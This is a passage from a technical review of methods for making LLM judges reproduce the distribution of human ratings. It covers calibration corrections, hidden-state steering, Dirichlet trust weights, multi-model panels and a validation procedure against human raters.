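Nakamura and colleagues also found that human disagreement depends on the wording of the instructions. For one of the 14 tasks, they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and all three relabelled the texts. Agreement among them (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same texts twice, but most of the recent models also agreed with them more under the new rules.

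A human soft label is specific to the guideline the raters used. If they all read the same guideline, none of their disagreement comes from differences between guidelines. Their votes therefore contain no equivalent of a judge's variance across several rubrics, although that variance may indicate that the guideline is unclear.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use sensitivity as one part of a warning score for individual items. Their method applies to panels of 5 to 17 judges and predicts when the panel's majority verdict is wrong. They model the log-odds that judge j prefers the first of two candidate answers on item i under prompt condition c as

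aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + noise

where qᵢ is the panel's shared preference, aⱼ is how strongly the judge follows it, and bⱼ is the judge's general leaning. The term δ_c is the shift that a changed prompt causes in all judges, and κⱼ_c is the additional shift in one judge. The changes were a swapped answer order, a stricter rubric and a rubric that asks the judge to check the evidence first. The warning score combines sensitivity to these changes with the panel's uncertainty and with a measure of how poorly each judge's probabilities fit those predicted from the rest of the panel.

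The reported figure is how often an item with a wrong verdict gets a higher warning score than an item with a right one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last two benchmarks had no changed prompts, so their warning scores use only the other two signals.

| Benchmark | Warning score | Best baseline | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.696 | 0.674 | Order |
| LLMBar | 0.654 | 0.640 | Order and rubric |
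| LLMEval² | 0.632 | 0.603 | Order and rubric |
| HaluEval | 0.732 | 0.728 | None |
| MMLU | 0.794 | 0.787 | None |

The advantage is larger on the benchmarks with changed prompts, as we would expect if sensitivity carried useful information. However, Ba and colleagues don't report results without the sensitivity signal, and two of the three benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items. The baselines also used only the original prompt, while the warning score used two to six times as many verdicts per item. Those extra verdicts could improve the predictions even if sensitivity were uninformative.

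The sensitivity score is further limited because the shifts δ_c and κⱼ_c are the same for every item. An item's score therefore depends on the preference the model infers for it, not on how far its verdicts moved, and mostly reflects how close the item is to a tie. The score doesn't capture an item's unusual reaction to rewording, although such items matter most to the opposing view.

Ba and colleagues compare the panel's verdict with one reference label per item, not with a human soft label. On Chatbot Arena, the label is a human preference between two chatbot answers. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a panel that picks the majority's choice still counts as wrong whenever the label comes from someone in the minority. A score that predicts these errors may reflect human disagreement, mistakes by the panel, or both, and one label per pair isn't enough to tell which.

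## What human labels and additional models can correct

An analyst who has human ratings for some items can use them to correct a judge's output on the others. The simplest corrections transform the judge's shares without changing the model, whether those shares come from repeated runs, token probabilities or a written forecast.

### Correcting the output

Inoshita and colleagues tried three such corrections on the four judges whose sampled emotion labels had diverged so widely from the raters'. Temperature scaling, applied here after the runs, raises every share to the power 1/T, using the same T for the whole dataset, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Bias correction measures how much more often the judge uses a category than the raters do and subtracts that difference on every item. If "disapproval" averages 0.30 of the judge's labels and 0.10 of the raters', the correction subtracts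 0.20 from each comment's "disapproval" share before rescaling. Isotonic regression fits a curve for each category that converts the judge's share into the human share that usually goes with it. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls.

Inoshita and colleagues fitted each correction on four fifths of the 2,000 comments and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the raters.

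| Judge | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the models, though it improved predictions for only 62% to 64% of comments. It made Qwen3-8B's predictions worse, and Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to that model's more balanced use of the categories, which left less bias to remove. The method also normally minimizes squared error one category at a time, so it is not guaranteed to reduce the divergence of the whole distribution. Every corrected judge still had a much higher divergence than the classifier fine-tuned on GoEmotions (0.299).

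Temperature scaling helped least, which suggests that the overall amount of spread was a small part of the problem. A larger part was that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B used "disapproval" far too often, which changing the temperature can't fix.

With two labels, a fitted curve can also correct the ranking of items by disagreement, which adjusting the temperature cannot do. Suppose a judge gives "toxic" a share of 0.9 on posts that divide raters evenly, and a share of 0.5 on posts that only 20% of raters call toxic. Its variances are 0.09 and 0.25, so it wrongly ranks the second group as more contested. A curve that maps 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 gives variances of 0.25 and 0.16, which puts the two groups in the right order.

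But the curve's only input is the judge's share. If the judge outputs 0.9 both for a post that splits raters 90 to 10 and for one that splits them evenly, the corrected share is 0.7 for both, which is the average of the two posts but wrong for each. Recent models that return the same verdict in every run give such a curve almost no information.

### A comparison of corrections

Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues (2026) propose a more flexible correction, NAPHA, in *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution*. NAPHA trains a small neural network to convert the distribution that a judge writes into the raters' distribution. It divides items into three groups by the entropy of the judge's distribution and trains a separate network for each, so confident and uncertain forecasts get different corrections.

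Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, rebuilt NAPHA from its description and compared it with other methods on 14 benchmarks. These cover ratings of summaries, conversations and chatbot answers, as well as textual inference, sentiment and moral verdicts on anecdotes. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B. Lyu and colleagues gave NAPHA token probabilities instead of the written distributions it was designed to take, so the scores below may differ from what Steindl and colleagues' original method would achieve. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance from the raters, calculated with natural logarithms, so its maximum is 0.83.

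| Method | Average of 14 benchmarks | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.220 |
| NAPHA, from probabilities | 0.449 | 0.227 |
| One network for all items | 0.416 | 0.243 |
| NAPHA, from log-probabilities | 0.396 | 0.221 |
| One fixed distribution per verdict | 0.393 | 0.253 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.214 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 0.198 |
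| Fine-tuning the judge | 0.338 | 0.184 |

Splitting the items into three groups helped only with plenty of training data. NAPHA did at least as well as the single network on all five benchmarks with more than 5,000 training items. On the nine with fewer than 1,200, it did no better and often did much worse, probably because each of its networks is trained on only a third of the data.

Dirichlet calibration is the best of the pure output corrections. It takes the logarithms of the judge's probabilities, multiplies them by a fitted matrix, adds a fitted constant for each label and converts the result back into probabilities. Unlike temperature scaling, it can move probability from one particular label to another.

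The row with a fixed distribution per verdict is the most informative. This method uses only the judge's most likely rating. If that rating is a 4, the item gets the distribution that human ratings typically have when the judge gives a 4. On a five-point scale, the method can therefore output only five distributions, yet it achieves about four fifths of the improvement of the best method without fine-tuning. Most of the gain from correcting this judge comes from learning how people use the scale rather than which items they disagree on. For example, about 85% of the ratings for the consistency of summaries are a 5, and on that benchmark this method alone reduced the judge's distance from 0.772 to 0.214.

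### Correcting the hidden state

Human-Residual Steering intervenes inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Lyu and colleagues add a correction to the hidden state at one layer and let the remaining layers compute the rating probabilities as usual:

h′ = h + αVa(x)

Here h is the original hidden state, and V holds a few directions, usually eight, that are the same for every item. The vector a(x) sets how far to move along each direction for item x, and α sets the overall strength. A linear formula computes a(x) from the hidden state and the judge's initial rating scores. Training adjusts V and this formula to fit individual human ratings, while the judge's weights stay frozen.

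Lyu and colleagues first measured how much a correction at one layer could achieve if it used the ratings of the item it was correcting. This oracle reduced the average distance from 0.565 to 0.179. The learned correction, which has no access to those ratings, reduced the distance to 0.352, achieving 55% of the oracle's improvement.

Steering generalizes to unrated items from the same benchmark. The test items came from different source texts than the training items, and steering beat every output correction on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Across four judges, it beat the best output correction in 46 of 52 comparisons, even though Lyu and colleagues chose that correction by its test score.

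It generalizes poorly to other benchmarks. The table covers seven benchmarks with five-point scales and uses the ranked probability score, which compares predicted and actual ratings cumulatively along the scale (lower is better). The uncorrected judge scored 1.096.

| Method | Trained on a different benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.732 | 0.489 |
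| Human-Residual Steering | 0.850 | 0.473 |
| Fine-tuning the judge | 0.786 | 0.450 |

Steering transferred worst of the methods compared, so an analyst with a new question or rater pool needs new labels. With only 100 training items, steering clearly beat Dirichlet calibration on one of three benchmarks and was slightly behind on the other two. These tests also used a full set of validation labels in addition to the 100 items, which a small project would not have.

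*Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trains the judge's weights to match the distribution of human ratings, and the fine-tuning row shows Lyu and colleagues' reconstruction of that method. It did best overall, but it adjusts 10.1 million parameters, while steering adjusts at most 115,000. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so they don't work on judges available only through an online service.

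Better judge distributions can also reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate an average over the whole corpus. Lyu and colleagues combined the steered judge with human ratings of 10% of the items on two chatbot benchmarks. The estimates were as precise as those from 38% to 39% more human ratings without a judge. The uncorrected judge either improved precision only slightly or reduced it.

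### How many labels a prediction is worth

All these methods output one distribution per item, without saying how far to trust it. Lail adds that missing quantity. The model treats the unknown human soft label as uncertain and describes it with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to spread belief over possible sets of shares. The belief centres on the judge's predicted shares q, and its weight λ, the trust, uses human labels as its unit. If λ is 5, the judge's prediction counts as much as five ratings. Updating is then simple addition:

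αₖ = λqₖ + cₖ

where cₖ is the number of raters who chose label k. The sum of the αₖ is α₀, the total evidence, which equals the trust plus the number of labels.

Suppose the judge predicts that 70% of raters will call a reply toxic, and λ is 5, so the prediction counts as 3.5 "toxic" labels and 1.5 "not toxic" labels. Four people then rate the reply, one as "toxic" and three as "not toxic". The totals become 4.5 and 4.5, so the expected share of "toxic" labels drops from 70% to 50%.

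With two labels and an expected share m, the variance of one further rating is m(1 − m). For a Dirichlet belief, this splits into

expected disagreement = m(1 − m) · α₀ / (α₀ + 1)

ignorance = m(1 − m) / (α₀ + 1)

The table shows both parts for the example, along with the same split in entropy.

| | Total variance | Disagreement | Ignorance | Total entropy | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
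| Prediction only | 0.210 | 0.175 | 0.035 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| After four labels | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The four labels reduced the ignorance but raised the total variance, because they showed that people are more divided than the judge had predicted. An analyst who looked only at the total would conclude that the labels had increased uncertainty and might buy more for the same reply. After another 100 evenly split labels, the total variance would still be 0.25, but the ignorance would be only about 0.002.

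Trust in the judge can differ between items. Lail fits the logarithm of this trust as a weighted sum of features, such as how much the prediction changes between paraphrased prompts, the judge's stated confidence, and how similar the item is to items people have already labelled. The fit is trained only on ordinary human labels, and it raises the trust where those labels tend to be close to the judge's predictions.

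Fitting how much weight to give a judge's prediction does not change the prediction itself. If a judge overestimates toxicity on every post, the fit reduces the weight on its predictions, but each estimate stays centred on the wrong share until enough human labels outweigh the prediction. Correcting the judge's output first and then fitting the weight would address both problems, if the analyst has enough labels for both steps.

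### Which items to send to people

Lail tested the split on the 3,113 textual-inference items of ChaosNLI. Each item started with zero to ten known labels, and the test compared several rules for choosing the 10% of items that should get more. Each rule's score was the total reduction in Manhattan distance from the raters' distribution, measured against 50 votes per item that the model had not seen.

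| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest total entropy | 8.2 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total entropy. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.7 to 11.9 units. The advantage grew with larger budgets and disappeared with smaller ones. The absolute gains are modest, since 15.0 units over roughly 311 items is about 0.05 per item on a scale from 0 to 2.

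Choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well. The fitted trust was about five labels for nearly every item, so the amount of evidence depended almost entirely on how many labels an item already had. The test therefore supports counting labels but gives no evidence that the model can recognize which predictions are bad. Showing that would require a dataset with many ratings per item, in which the judge is much more familiar with some items than with others. Lail knows of no public dataset like this.

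Such data might show the same pattern as Lail's simulations, where entropy ranking lost about a third of the achievable improvement when items differed only in their number of labels, and none when trust and label counts were both identical across items. The fit could use stated confidence even when it was systematically backwards, because the fit learned to reverse the sign. It lost nearly all its advantage when confidence carried no information and nothing else visible indicated how the quality of the predictions varied.

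An analyst who wants to find the posts that divide people needs the model's estimate of disagreement, which is less accurate than its estimate of ignorance. On dice with known bias, the ignorance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error, while the disagreement estimate had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true disagreement.

### Several models instead of one

Different models have different training, so disagreements between them might resemble human disagreements more closely than disagreements between runs of a single model do. Nakamura and colleagues found good evidence for this in 14 political science tasks. They measured how 13 models divided on each text with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that chose one of the two labels. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the seven tasks with higher agreement among the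 three researchers, the average impurity was 0.075 on texts where the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

Three coders give only a crude measure of disagreement, but Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 online workers, about 11 for each task. Disagreement among the workers, measured by Gini impurity, was 0.14 higher on the ten texts per task that divided the models most than on the ten that divided them least. The difference would be smaller for typical texts than for these extremes, but the result still shows that disagreement between models can predict disagreement in a separate group of people.

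*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Three people and five models rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages on two subjective criteria and on task quality, which has verifiable requirements. The table gives the average correlations between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Model and model | Person and person | Model and person |
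|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but agreed much less with people. If models and people measured the same quality with independent errors, the last column would be the geometric mean of the other two, or 0.36 for linguistic acceptability. Dividing the observed 0.207 by 0.36 gives 0.58, which estimates the correlation between the models' shared standard and the human one. The same calculation gives 0.83 for task quality. The two standards therefore match fairly well only where the criterion is checkable.

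Adding models to the panel averages out their individual errors but not the standard they share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels with one held-out person, scoring both against the average of the other two people. They report angles, and the correlations below are the cosines of those angles. The values in the column for an unlimited panel are extrapolated from panels of one to five models.

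| Criterion | One model | Five models | Unlimited panel | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize that no panel of these models, however large, would match one person on the subjective criteria. The shortfall is small, though, and on hallucinations it is well within the extrapolation's uncertainty. Overall, five models are slightly less useful than one extra human rater on the subjective criteria and more useful than one on task quality.

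The standard formula for correlated votes explains why large panels level off. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, n models count as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0.4, 13 models count as 2.2 votes, and no panel can exceed 2.5. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that correlated errors can reduce a panel to a few effective votes. Choosing models from different companies is no safeguard, because the three most similar pairs of judges on a health benchmark that Mukherjee and colleagues also tested were each from different developers.

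The two sets of findings are compatible, mainly because they are about different things. Mukherjee and colleagues compare which answers get high scores, while Nakamura and colleagues compare which texts cause disagreement. Members of a panel can share a bias about what makes an answer good and still disagree most often on borderline cases.

The averages in Nakamura and colleagues' study could also hide texts on which the models all agreed but the researchers did not. An average Gini impurity of 0.25 could mean that the models split about 85 to 15 on every text that divided the researchers, or that they split evenly on half of those texts and were unanimous on the other half. Because models may agree on texts that divide people, their agreement is weaker evidence of what people think than their disagreement is.

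The tasks differ as well. Nakamura and colleagues used yes-or-no questions with written definitions, and most of their models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, so there was little difference between the researchers' standard and those models' standard. Ratings of language quality in Odia or Telugu depend more on local knowledge, and the same five models came much closer to people when the criterion could be checked.

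Clearer instructions can make a panel more unanimous without making it more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rubrics that Claude Opus 5.5 had clarified without seeing any human labels. The judges agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, clearer rules did bring most recent models closer to people, but the people had also relabelled the texts.

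A panel of different models is still likely to work better than rerunning one model. In Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, how well the spread of a model's repeated answers signalled ambiguity depended on the model. But *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each added judge also needs human labels, because a method that weighs more judges has more to learn from the same labelled sample.

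### Using a panel to bound an estimate

Nakamura and colleagues also use a panel of models to flag texts on which more than one label is defensible, without assuming that the models split as human raters would. They then calculate a range for the share of texts in the corpus that have a given label. Suppose the models clearly label 300 of 1,000 posts toxic and 450 harmless, and disagree about 250. The toxic share then ranges from 30%, if all the disputed posts are counted as harmless, to 55%, if they are all counted as toxic.

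People then correct the models' flags. They check a random sample of 100 posts and find 34 ambiguous, whereas the models had flagged 27 of the 100. This difference raises the estimated share of ambiguous posts by 7 points, from 25% to 32%, and widens the range by 7 points. The range is valid only if the labels on unambiguous posts are right, and it doesn't measure how people would divide on the ambiguous ones.

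### Validating a judge's spread

Even with these corrections, users need to test a judge's spread on the items they want to use it for. The following procedure applies to any of the three routes and to panels.

1. Draw a random sample from the actual corpus, for example 200 items, and have 20 people rate each one with the same guideline and answer options that the judge gets.
2. Set aside part of the sample for fitting corrections, and keep items from the same source text on the same side of the split. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, even a simple rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 rated items.
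3. Fix the model version, prompt, temperature, answer order and number of runs. Changing any of these calls for a new test.
4. Compute the noise ceiling by comparing random halves of the raters, on the same measure that will score the judge.
5. Score the judge's spread and several trivial baselines on the test items.

The noise ceiling for a correlation is the square root of the reliability of the human variances. Suppose the variances from the two halves of the 20 raters correlate at r = 0.6 across items. The reliability for all 20 raters is then 2r/(1 + r) = 0.75, so a judge that predicted every true variance exactly could expect a correlation of √0.75, or 0.87. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.35 by this ceiling gives a correlation of about 0.40 with the true variances.

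A comparison of judge models and people must also use the same target for both, because the average of several raters is less noisy than one person's ratings and therefore easier to match. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared models with the average of three people, the correlation on task quality was 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two individual people. When they compared models with individual people, the correlation was only 0.418.

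An obvious baseline on a rating scale is how close the judge's average score is to the midpoint, because with an average of m on a scale from 1 to 5, the variance can be at most (5 − m)(m − 1). Ranking items by this formula doesn't require measuring the judge's spread. If the spread doesn't predict human disagreement better than this baseline, the repeated runs have added only a more precise average. For yes-or-no questions, the variance depends only on the average's distance from 50%, so the baseline and the spread rank items identically, and a single written forecast is a better comparison.

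Comparison with two more baselines helps test whether a method is only hedging or has learned only the rating scale. The first baseline assigns every item the average human distribution. The second assigns each item the human distribution typical of items that received the same single verdict from the judge.

Using the judge's spread to rank items for human review is a separate decision from using it to replace a human soft label. To test the ranking, one can average the human variance of the tenth of items with the most judge spread. This average might be 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the whole sample and 0.15 for the tenth that the midpoint baseline picks. If half the raters choose the tenth and the other half supply the variances, the result might be 0.22. The judge would then capture 58% of the achievable gain over the whole-sample average, and the baseline 42%. That difference may justify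 the extra runs for a moderation team with limited reviewers, even if the judge's shares are badly off.

A judge can replace a soft label only if its shares are accurate. A convenient measure of this accuracy is the number of human raters whose shares would have the same average squared error. Suppose the average human variance on yes-or-no items is 0.16 after correction for the number of raters. With 20 raters per item, sampling noise adds 0.16/20 = 0.008 to the average squared gap between the judge's share and the human share. If the observed average squared gap is 0.048, the judge's own error is 0.040, which matches that of 0.16/0.040 = 4 raters. The judge could stand in for a panel of three on such items, but not for a panel of ten.
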